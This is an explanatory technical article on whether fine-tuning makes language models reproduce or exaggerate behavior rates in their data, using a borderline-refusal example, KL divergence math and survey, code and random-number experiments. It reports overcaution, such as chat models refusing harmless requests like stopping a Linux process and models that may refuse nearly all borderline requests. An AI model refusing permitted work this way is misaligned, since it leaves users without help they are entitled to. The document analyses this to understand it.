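# Whether Fine-Tuned Language Models Reproduce or Sharpen the Behavior Frequencies in Their Training Data

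## What it means to match or exaggerate a behavior rate

Fine-tuning further trains a language model, which has already learned to predict text, on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to give a model habits, such as answering a question instead of continuing it, keeping to a format, or refusing dangerous requests. Many of these habits need to occur at the right rate. A chat model is useless if it refuses every request and hazardous if it refuses none, so it matters how the frequency of a behavior in the examples affects its frequency in the model's responses.

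Suppose a dataset contains borderline requests that a careful person might either answer or decline, such as how to pick a lock or which household chemicals react badly together. The responses refuse in 70 percent of the examples and comply in 30 percent. After training on this dataset, a model may match that rate by refusing about 70 percent of new requests of the same kind, or exaggerate it by refusing nearly all of them. Reviewers would not find the cause of the exaggeration by checking examples one at a time, because each response is acceptable on its own.

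There is evidence for both matching and exaggeration. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained models on samples from known populations and found that, with enough examples, the variety in the models' answers moved toward the variety in the population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, one choice per call. It chose the 70 percent option in all 200 calls. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Jang and colleagues specified the 70/30 split in the prompt of a finished product whose training data is not public. Their experiment is evidence about the general effects of fine-tuning, not about whether a model reproduces a particular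 rate in its training data.

In 2023, several chat models refused harmless questions because of single alarming words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a user who wanted to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, and got a lecture on harming living beings. Lambert attributes such refusals not only to the training method but also to developers' guidelines for the data. These guidelines set a balance between safety and other abilities, and the finished models varied around that intended balance.

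### From tokens to a probability of refusing

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, producing a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The program running the model draws a token from the list, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the model outputs the entire list at each step, and picking a token from it is a separate operation.

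A model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, so the probability that it refuses is the sum of the probabilities of every response a reader would classify as a refusal. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a coin toss. Probability is split between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", although both report the same event, and it is unclear how to classify "probably heads". A response that declines half of a request and answers the other half is just as hard to classify. Any measured refusal rate therefore depends on what the classifier, human or automatic, counts as a refusal.

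### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses, using the same method as pretraining, the first and largest round of training, which uses general text. For each token of an example response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. The training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its scores, to lower the average loss over one small batch of examples at a time. In the refusal dataset, 70 percent of the examples push probability toward refusing and 30 percent push it toward complying.

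Preference fine-tuning starts from judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods use a penalty, whose strength is called beta, to keep the model close to its starting point, the reference model. Korbak and Perez (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward without this penalty collapses the model onto a degenerate distribution.

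In SFT data, a 70/30 split is how often each behavior appears in the responses. In preference data, it might mean that annotators favored the refusal in 70 percent of pairs, which indicates which response they judged better but not how often a model should refuse.

### KL divergence in both directions

The penalty in preference fine-tuning and the loss in SFT both rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q,

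KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Because P supplies the weights in the average, swapping P and Q changes the answer.

Suppose 70 percent of the responses in the data are refusals and the model refuses 99 percent of the time. The forward KL divergence, which puts the data first, is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.01), or about 0.778. The reverse KL divergence, which puts the model first, is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.7) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.3), or about 0.309. The gap between the two widens as the model's refusal rate approaches 100 percent.

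| Model's probability of refusing | Forward KL (data first) | Reverse KL (model first) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 99% | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 99.9% | 1.462 | 0.350 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.357 |

A model that never complies has an infinite forward penalty, because it assigns zero probability to the compliant responses that make up 30 percent of the data. Its reverse penalty is only ln(1/0.7), because that penalty is averaged over the model's own responses, none of which comply.

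SFT minimizes the forward divergence because, as Lambert shows, the average SFT loss equals the forward divergence plus the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the data is and which training can't change. For the refusal dataset, the entropy is 0.611. A model that refuses 70 percent of the time has an average loss of 0.611 on the choice between refusing and complying, and a model that refuses 99 percent of the time has an average loss of 1.389. RLHF with the usual penalty minimizes a reverse divergence from a distribution that the reward and the reference model define together, not from the SFT data.

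A mode is a peak of a distribution, here one of the likely kinds of response. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because it penalizes a model for leaving out anything the target contains, and reverse KL mode-seeking because it lets a model concentrate on one peak and leave out the rest. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, call SFT the mode-covering objective and reinforcement learning the mode-seeking one, without qualification. These labels alone don't establish that the direction of the divergence makes SFT copy behavior rates and preference fine-tuning exaggerate them.

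However, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these labels hold only when the model is too rigid to fit its target. If a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two humps, forward KL spreads it over both and reverse KL places it on one. A model flexible enough to represent both humps reaches the target with either direction. The model in the refusal example is flexible enough, because on one kind of prompt it needs to get only one number right, and both columns of the table reach zero only at 70 percent. The direction of the divergence is therefore a poor explanation if preference fine-tuning pushes refusals to 99 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues point instead to the target, which can itself be lopsided.

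### Share, probability and rate

Three numbers in the example are easy to confuse. The training share is the fraction of training responses that show the behavior, here 70 percent, which can be counted directly. The probability in the trained weights is how likely the behavior is for a given prompt, according to the model's scores. The behavior rate is the fraction of sampled responses that show the behavior, which is what users see and most studies report. Aboulalaâ criticizes a similar confusion in the technical literature, where the law of the language, the frequencies in the corpus and the fitted model are often all written P.

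Training alone determines how far the probability in the weights departs from the training share, but the behavior rate can depart further for other reasons. One is temperature, a sampling setting that divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, so values below 1 make likely tokens even likelier. Another is chance, since a model with a true refusal probability of 70 percent will often refuse between 64 and 76 percent of the time in 200 samples. A single run at 75 percent is therefore no evidence of exaggeration.

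Matching means that a behavior rate equals the training share for the same kind of prompt. Sharpening means that the rate is further from 50 percent than the training share, on the same side. For example, a model sharpens if it refuses 90 percent of the time when the training share is 70 percent, or 10 percent of the time when the share is 30 percent. Mode collapse is the broader term for outputs that concentrate on one or a few answers where the comparison distribution has many. In an extreme case from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which examines how models pick a number from 1 to 30, Google's gemma-3-4b-it put practically all of its probability on one number.

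### Measuring the exaggeration

Log-odds measure sharpening better than percentage points do. Raising the refusal rate from 70 to 80 percent cuts compliance by a third, while raising it from 89 to 99 percent cuts compliance by a factor of eleven. Both are ten-point increases, but the second is larger in log-odds. The log-odds of refusing are the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. For the training data, they are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

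The log-odds multiplier is the model's log-odds for a behavior divided by the data's. A value of 1 is matching and a value above 1 is sharpening. Between 0 and 1, the model is closer to an even split than its data, and below 0 it favors the opposite outcome. If 70 percent of the training examples are refusals, the data's log-odds are 0.847. A model that refuses 99 percent of the time has log-odds of 4.595, so its multiplier is 4.595/0.847, or about 5.4. With the same data, a multiplier of 2 gives a refusal rate of about 84 percent, and 3 gives about 93 percent. The effect of a multiplier varies greatly with the share in the data. A multiplier of 2 raises a 55 percent share only to 60 percent, but it raises 90 percent to almost 99.

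The measure is undefined for a 50/50 dataset, whose log-odds are zero. It becomes infinite if every sampled response refuses, and then the data supports only a lower bound. For example, 200 refusals in 200 samples are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as low as 98.5 percent. For a dataset with a 70 percent share of refusals, that means a multiplier of at least 4.9.

A more serious limit is that stretching and shifting can produce the same result on one dataset, so finding more of the majority behavior at a single share does not show that models exaggerate majorities. Suppose that training on the 70 percent dataset yields 99 percent refusals. Fine-tuning may have stretched the rate by multiplying the log-odds of refusal in the data, or something unrelated to the share, such as a cautious starting model, may have shifted it by adding a constant 3.75 to the log-odds. Training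 on a second dataset in which only 30 percent of responses are refusals would separate the two explanations. The model would refuse about 1 percent of the time under stretching and about 95 percent under the constant shift.

Two other measures are common in this research. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, and it ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Between the 70/30 data and a model at 99 percent it is 0.29, and at 99.9 percent it is 0.299, so it barely changes between rare compliance and almost none. The collision ratio, which Skobelev and colleagues use, is the probability that two independent model answers agree, divided by the probability that two answers from the target population agree. Two answers from a 70/30 population agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. For a model at 99 percent the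 probability is 0.98, so the ratio is 1.69. Unlike the multiplier, the collision ratio works at a 50/50 split and extends to questions with many possible answers.

### When matching is the wrong goal

Whether a model should match its data depends on what its probabilities are used for, which none of these measures can determine. Wagner and Abend distinguish two tasks. Distribution estimation aims to reproduce the frequencies of whatever process generated the data, while response prediction aims to return the single best answer. The two tasks call for different probabilities even when the model has the same information.

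Wagner and Abend give the example of a model guessing the unseen tosses of a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Guessing heads every time is right in 70 percent of cases, while matching the coin by guessing heads 70 percent of the time is right in only 58 percent. A model is most accurate when it puts all its probability on the most likely answer, so training or prompting it to be right can make its output look collapsed. Wagner and Abend therefore suggest that some of what other researchers report as mode collapse may be optimal behavior for a prediction task. They recommend that users who want the actual odds ask the model to state them in words or numbers instead of reading them from its token probabilities.

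Their argument also complicates the comparison with training data. If the training examples are predictions by people who always called the likelier side, heads, then 100 percent of the examples are heads. A model that always predicts heads matches that data perfectly, but appears to exaggerate when compared with the coin. Anyone who claims that a model sharpens a rate therefore has to state the baseline.

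*Express Your Doubts* is a position paper, and its case is strongest for questions that have a correct answer. For other uses, a model has to reproduce the frequencies. A model that stands in for survey respondents fails if every simulated person holds the majority view. Aboulalaâ makes the general point for text, noting that if a continuation is right in 45 percent of contexts, a model that always writes it over-represents it.

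Refusals don't fit neatly into either description. If the 30 percent of responses that comply came from annotators who misread the guidelines, a model that almost always refuses has corrected an error. If those responses reflect a reasonable difference of judgment, the model has lost a view its developers meant to keep. Exact matching also has a drawback, at least when the model samples each response independently: a user who sends the same request five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

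## The case that supervised fine-tuning copies the frequencies in its data

A model minimizes the supervised fine-tuning loss by matching the frequencies in its training data, as a few lines of algebra show. This is the main reason to expect that a model will refuse 70 percent of the time if 70 percent of its training responses are refusals. Experiments with survey answers, random numbers and invented biographies support this prediction to differing degrees.

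### Why the loss is lowest at 70 percent

Treat refusing or complying as a single choice, and let q be the model's probability of refusing. Each refusal in the data contributes −ln q to the loss and each compliant response contributes −ln(1 − q), so the average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), or q = 0.7. The second derivative, 0.7/q² + 0.3/(1 − q)², is positive everywhere, so this is the curve's only minimum. The curve is shallow there, so a ten-point error raises the loss only slightly, from 0.611 at 70 percent to 0.632 at 60 percent or 0.639 at 80 percent.

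The less probable the model found an example, the harder that example pushes it, so the model need not end up always refusing even though more than twice as many examples push toward refusing as toward complying. A refusal pushes the log-odds of refusing up with a strength of 1 − q, and a compliant response pushes them down with a strength of q, where q is the model's current probability of refusing. The total push in each direction is this strength multiplied by the share of examples of that kind.

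| Model's probability of refusing | Push up from refusals | Push down from compliant responses | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.200 up |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.070 | 0.270 | 0.200 down |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0.297 | 0.290 down |

If 70 percent of the training examples are refusals, their effect balances that of the compliant examples when the model refuses 70 percent of the time. Refusals are more common, but at that rate each one changes the model less than a compliant example does. If the model refuses more often than that, the compliant examples have the larger total effect and bring the rate back down. At a 99 percent refusal rate, another refusal barely changes the model, while each compliant example lowers the rate strongly.

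Other losses share this property. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) covers a family of scoring rules whose expected score is best only when the model predicts the true probabilities. One is the Brier score, which is based on squared error. In the refusal example, its average is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is also lowest at q = 0.7. Absolute error lacks the property because its average, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, keeps falling until q reaches 1. A model trained on it would therefore always refuse.

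The result extends to any number of outcomes. A lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that, for each context in the data, the distribution with the lowest cross-entropy matches the observed frequencies of what followed that context. If a context occurs 200 times and a refusal follows 140 times, the best prediction is a 70 percent chance of refusal.

A model that matches the token frequencies in its data also matches the frequencies of whole responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose that 60 percent of the training responses begin with "I", 20 percent with "Sorry" and 20 percent with "First". Of those beginning with "I", five in six continue with "can't" and are refusals, and the rest continue with "would" and are answers. All the responses beginning with "Sorry" are refusals, and all those beginning with "First" are answers. A model that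 matches these frequencies writes "I can't" in 0.6 × 5/6, or 50 percent, of its responses. Adding the 20 percent that begin with "Sorry" gives a refusal rate of 70 percent, the same as in the data, even though the training never used refusal as a category.

### What the argument assumes

Training may not reach the lowest loss identified by the algebra. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the true distribution of the text is optimal for next-word prediction, but cautions that limits of optimization, statistics and expressivity keep real models from reaching it.

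The behavior rate in a small dataset can differ from the one its developers intended. If annotators as a whole would refuse 70 percent of borderline requests, the share of refusals in a sample of 50 responses has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The sample could easily contain 64 or 76 percent refusals, and a model that fit it perfectly would reproduce that sampling error. With 5,000 responses, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.65 points.

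The model also needs enough capacity to refuse borderline requests with a probability of 0.7 while still answering harmless requests and refusing plainly dangerous ones.

Training then has to reach the optimum for the whole population of such requests. If it stops early, the model stays near the rate it started with. If it runs too long, it can push the model toward memorizing individual examples. This follows from the lemma, because a typical dataset pairs each request with a single response, so whatever that response did has an observed frequency of 100 percent in that exact context. A model that memorizes every example therefore has the lowest possible training loss. Its rate on new requests depends on how it generalizes, which researchers have also studied with image classifiers trained on wrong labels.

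The behavior rate equals the probability in the weights only if the model is sampled at temperature 1 with no filter on the tokens. If a single token determined whether the model refused or complied, a temperature of 0.5 would double the log-odds and raise a 70 percent rate to 84 percent.

### Splitting the error into variance, bias and alignment

No real training run fully meets these conditions. Skobelev and colleagues worked out how far the variety of a model's answers can then depart from its target. A collision ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than the target population's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. At a ratio of 2, the model has half as many effective choices, so if the population's variety is equivalent to an even choice among four answers, the model's is equivalent to an even choice between two.

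Suppose a developer repeats the same fine-tuning many times, with a fresh sample of data each time. Let p be the target distribution, and let b be the bias, which is the models' average distribution minus p. The expected collision ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p).

V is the variance of the models' probabilities across runs, summed over the possible answers. The squared bias, ‖b‖², is the sum of the squared average errors. The alignment term, 2p·b, is positive when those errors raise the probability of answers that are common in the target. C(p) is the probability that two answers drawn from the target are the same, which is 0.58 for a 70/30 split. The formula follows from the definition of variance, so it holds for any method of fitting a model.

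Some invented outcomes for the refusal dataset show how the terms behave.

| Refusal rates over repeated runs | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% in half the runs, 80% in the other half | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.17 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.90 |

Variance and squared bias can only raise the ratio, while alignment can raise or lower it. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse or its opposite. But if the average is exactly right, any disagreement between runs makes the models look slightly collapsed, as in the example where half refuse 60 percent of the time and half refuse 80 percent. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that training favors majorities.

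The initial sign of the alignment term depends on the starting model. Two random responses from the 70/30 data agree with each other 58 percent of the time. A cautious model that already refuses 95 percent of borderline requests agrees with a random response from the data 68 percent of the time, so alignment is positive. A model that starts at 50 percent refusals agrees with one 50 percent of the time, so alignment is negative.

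Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The right-hand side contains the forward KL divergence, which is the amount by which the model's expected loss on fresh data exceeds the lowest possible loss. In the proof, agreement is an average over pairs of answers, where a pair counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Two such averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. A pair has twice the divergence of a single answer, so the factors of two cancel, leaving the square root of the single-answer divergence.

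For the 70/30 data, an excess loss of 0.01 limits the gap in agreement to 0.1, so the refusal rate can't exceed 80 percent. Computing the KL divergence directly lowers this limit to about 76 percent. A model that fits its data well enough therefore can't have collapsed, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will achieve such a fit.

The collision ratio alone can't show that a model matches the frequencies in its training data. If 70 percent of the training examples are refusals, a model that refuses 30 percent of the time has the same ratio as one that refuses 70 percent of the time. A full test also has to compare the frequency of each answer.

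### Ten thousand models per language

For their first experiment, Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages in which the next token depends on the previous 16. Because they wrote the rules, they knew every target probability exactly. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes, which let them measure variance and bias separately.

For one language with 1,024 tokens, the models started from random weights, and their initial output was much too varied, with a collision ratio of about 0.24. After training on the smallest dataset, 32,000 sequences, their output was still too varied on average. On most of the larger datasets it was too concentrated, because variance and squared bias outweighed an alignment term that stayed negative throughout.

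Models for the other language, which had 50,000 tokens, started with the opposite problem. Skobelev and colleagues had first trained them to favor 32 common tokens, so their initial ratio was about 5.2. With only 500 sequences of target data, the average ratio was still about 4.5. The alignment term had turned negative, so variance alone could account for that excess. Alignment was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it accounted for at most 31 percent of the excess.

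More data eventually moved the models toward the target in both languages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the languages and model sizes also differed, and the models with random weights were trained from scratch, not fine-tuned. But the results at 500 sequences suggest that, if the error is mostly variance, a developer who fine-tunes once on a small dataset may get a model that refuses too often, and a second run on fresh examples may produce one that refuses too rarely.

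### Learning how people answer surveys

The second experiment is closer to the refusal example because its data contained different answers to the same prompt. Skobelev and colleagues used two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and the international World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. Each training response was the letter one real respondent had chosen. If 70 percent of a group favored a policy, about 70 percent of the training responses to that group's prompt were the letter for favoring it.

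Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned two models from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here less than 1 percent of the total. They read the probability of each letter directly from the model's scores, so neither sampling noise nor a low temperature affected the results.

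Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave answers that were too alike on every survey, with median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the medians for all four models on all three surveys stayed within 10 percent of 1. For a question with a 70/30 split, a ratio in that range means that between about 60 and 76 percent of the model's answers go to the majority option.

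Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes made a model's answers less varied. Qwen3.5-2B started with almost the right variety, but its answers to the General Social Survey lost more than half of their effective variety (a median ratio of 2.22) before recovering.

| Model, on the General Social Survey | Median ratio before fine-tuning | Highest median at any dataset size | Median with all the data |
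|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The experiment can't show what caused the setback, because separating variance from bias would have required repeated runs at each dataset size. It does show that having the right variety before fine-tuning doesn't prevent the setback when data is scarce.

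It is easy to infer too much from the 3,000-example threshold. The General Social Survey part of the experiment had 376 questions, so 3,000 examples provide only about eight answers per question, divided among many demographic groups. That is far too few to show whether a particular group splits 70/30 or 60/40. A model can use these examples to learn roughly how much people disagree about such questions before it learns which groups hold which views.

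Total variation distance measures the closer kind of match, and it fell almost steadily as the datasets grew. The median distance for a question and group ranged from 0.318 to 0.763 before fine-tuning and from 0.057 to 0.109 after fine-tuning on all the data (up to 4.7 million examples). On a question where people split 70/30, the distances after fine-tuning would put the model's share for the majority answer about 6 to 11 points too high or too low. Part of the remaining distance probably comes from sampling error in the human data, since 60 respondents give only a rough estimate of how their group splits.

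That comparison included people whose answers were in the training data, so Skobelev and colleagues repeated it with respondents they had not used for training or for monitoring the loss. The median ratios after full training were 1.03 to 1.08, still close to matching but consistently slightly too concentrated. The median total variation distance was 0.187 to 0.282, although this test included groups with as few as five answers, whose frequencies are very noisy.

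### Programs instead of single letters

To test responses longer than a one-letter survey answer, Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming-contest problems. They fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs that had passed the contests' tests, then sampled 32 programs per problem from each model at temperature 1.

Two long programs are almost never identical, so this experiment measured how similar their structures were instead of counting exact matches. Skobelev and colleagues converted each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments and variable names, and counted the insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other. Similarity is closer to 1 when fewer edits are needed relative to the size of the trees. The collision ratio compares the average similarity among the model's programs with the average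 among the human-written programs.

On problems that allowed a comparison before and after training, the Qwen models began with programs more varied than people's, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and finished at 0.92 and 1.00. The Gemma models began with programs less varied than people's, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.64, and both finished at 0.97. Training therefore narrowed the Qwen models' output, barely changed the first Gemma model's, and made the second Gemma model's much more varied. The last result is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT always narrows a model's output.

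The measure covers only output that parses as Python. For Qwen3.5-4B, that was 13.5 percent of the output before fine-tuning and 89.7 percent afterward, so the before and after ratios cover very different shares of the model's output. Structural similarity also can't show whether a model uses each solution method as often as people do.

### Training on draws from known distributions

The probabilities of a random process, such as flipping a weighted coin, can be exact, unlike survey frequencies, which are estimates. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with prompts to draw one random number from a named probability distribution. The models had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The training prompts covered 24 types of distribution in 1,988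 settings.

The experiment compared two ways of teaching a model the same probabilities. One, the hard-target method, was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on samples. A program drew a value from the named distribution, and the model trained on it as the correct response. Each prompt appeared 32 times, with a new draw each time. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, about 22 of the draws would be heads.

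The soft-target method trains the model on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the possible answers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each digit is a token. The target for the first digit is then 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "2". After a "1", the target for the next digit is 5/7 for "0" and 2/7 for "2". The loss is the KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities at each step.

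Both methods minimize their loss at the same distribution, but individual samples give a noisier training signal. Baldelli and colleagues gave the hard-target method about ten times as many weight updates as the other method (1,988 versus 189). The two performed similarly in the main experiment, and in a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, the difference was not statistically significant. Training on single samples was evidently enough for a model to learn a distribution, as expected from the cross-entropy argument.

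The main test used 12 types of distribution that were absent from training, including a weighted coin and mixtures with several peaks. Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers per prompt at temperature 1 and measured the average distance those numbers would have to move to match the target, relative to the target's width. Across the main tests, fine-tuning reduced this error by a median factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B on the unfamiliar types, the error fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft targets and to 0.116 with hard ones. A few enormous numbers inflated the errors of some original models, especially Llama models, so the largest apparent gains deserve less weight.

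No sampling temperature let an original model match its fine-tuned versions in both valid output and accuracy. The improvement from fine-tuning also held across different wordings of the prompt.

These models learned more than a single frequency from their training data. They had no examples to copy for an unfamiliar distribution, so they had to turn a description into the right frequencies. GPT-4o failed at this task when Jang and colleagues asked it to split its choices 70/30. Other models can evidently learn to do much better through the same kind of training that supposedly causes collapse.

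Some of the gain carried over to requests that state no probabilities. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B originally answered Wednesday 80 percent of the time. After either kind of training, the most common day made up about 40 percent of answers, still far above the 14 percent that an even choice would give. When Gemma-3-27B-it was asked for a random city, its top four cities originally made up 74 percent of its answers. That share fell to 15 percent with soft targets and 24 percent with hard ones.

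The transfer had exceptions. Across 102 requests for random words, names and other items, the share of distinct answers rose significantly for eight of the 12 models but fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share dropped from 52.5 percent to about 18 percent.

The average score on a short version of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems, also fell under strict grading, from 0.494 to 0.321 with soft targets and to 0.414 with hard targets. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers may have shifted the models toward short answers without the reasoning that such problems need. Scores on several other benchmarks held steady or improved slightly. A developer who trains a model on very short responses to get a particular refusal rate can therefore change other behavior as well.

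### Two contradictory facts

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. For example, one biography might say that Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm, and the other that he attended the University of Ohfgrgr. Both university names were random strings, so nothing the models had learned earlier would favor either. The study aimed to find where in a network such conflicts arise, but it also measured how much probability the models gave each version of a fact.

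Pham and colleagues trained the models on the whole collection 20 or 40 times, depending on the model, with the usual next-token loss. They then gave the models the beginning of each contradictory biography in five wordings and recorded the probability of the first token of each version.

| Model | Mean probability of one version | Mean probability of the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 |
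| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On average, two versions that appeared equally often in the data received nearly equal probabilities, even after dozens of passes through it. But an average over 1,000 people can hide strong preferences on individual prompts if some prompts favor one version and some favor the other. In GPT-2 XL, the two probabilities differed by an average of about 0.27 to 0.36 within a single prompt, depending on the wording. A gap of 0.27 could be 0.56 for one university and 0.29 for the other.

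The version a model predicted often depended on the wording of the prompt. For 49 percent of the people, each version was GPT-2 XL's top prediction in at least one of the five wordings. In the other models, this happened for 65 to 69 percent. The models could therefore often produce either version, though they didn't weight the two equally on every prompt.

An even split is also a poor test for sharpening. A training method that raised a frequency of 70 percent to 99 percent would still leave one of 50 percent unchanged, unless random differences between examples favored one side. The experiment would be more informative if one biography appeared in 70 percent of the texts about a person and the other in 30 percent.

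The comparison models had trained on only one version of each biography, so that version's share of the training data was 100 percent, yet they gave its key token a mean probability of only 0.60 to 0.66 on the same prompts. A model can thus fall well short of the share in its data when it has to recall a fact in a wording it did not train on.

### From short answers to conversation

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the answer was a letter, a number or a name and the researchers knew the target frequencies. None of the experiments trained a model on data with a chosen share of refusals and then measured how often it refused. They also don't explain the narrow output that researchers have reported in released chat models, or rule out causes of overshooting other than a shortage of data.

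The mathematical guarantee weakens as responses get longer. Skobelev and colleagues' limit depends on the divergence over the whole response, which is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If a 300-token reply has an average excess loss of 0.01 per token, the total is 3 and its square root is 1.73. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit excludes nothing. Their CodeNet results show that long output can still move toward its target, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

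During SFT, the model predicts each token from a real example's earlier tokens, but in conversation it continues its own text. An unusual choice early in a reply can lead it into a context that the data barely covers, where its probabilities are less reliable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a limit on the resulting gap between the entropy of a model's own text and its loss on real text. If the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, the gap at token t is at most ε + √(εt). With ε at 0.01, that limit rises from 0.11 at the first token to 1.01 at the hundredth.

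Some behaviors are more exposed to this problem than others. A model that refuses usually does so in its opening words, so the refusal rate may depend on only a few token choices, as with a survey answer. Hedging can enter at any sentence. If a model independently adds a caveat to each of ten sentences with a probability of 10 percent, 65 percent of its replies contain at least one. Raising that probability to 15 percent raises the share to 80 percent, so an error of 5 percentage points per sentence becomes an error of 15 points in the share of replies that hedge.

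## The case that fine-tuning narrows a model toward one answer

Finished chat models usually give less varied answers than their base models, which have only been pretrained. This is the main observation behind the view that fine-tuning pushes frequencies toward extremes. Unlike the survey and random-number experiments, these studies use released models whose training the researchers did not design. The researchers compare a model's answers with those of its base model or with a split they specify in the prompt.

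### The mode-collapse debate of 2022 and 2023

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compared two older OpenAI models, davinci and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained only text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, saying that the question has no single answer, and it often assigned more than 99 percent probability to one next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising the temperature did not restore variety. At a temperature of 1.9, the output still followed the usual reply at first, then soon became nonsense.

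janus attributed the repetition to RLHF, but had first suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning examples contained a stock, inoffensive reply to controversial questions, which the model then applied to a question about bugs. However, text-davinci-002 was just as repetitive when it wrote comic forum posts about an AI system's lawyer. The narrator walked out in post after post, and the fine-tuning data was unlikely to include such posts.

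OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, as several sources later told janus, who added a correction at the top of the post. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), by researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the work, describes the model as fine-tuned on highly rated samples, which is a supervised method. The researchers tried the random-integer prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and it did not settle on 97. Across several such prompts, the base model was not consistently the most varied. The base model davinci also produced the narrator's exit, in six of ten continuations at a temperature of 0.3.

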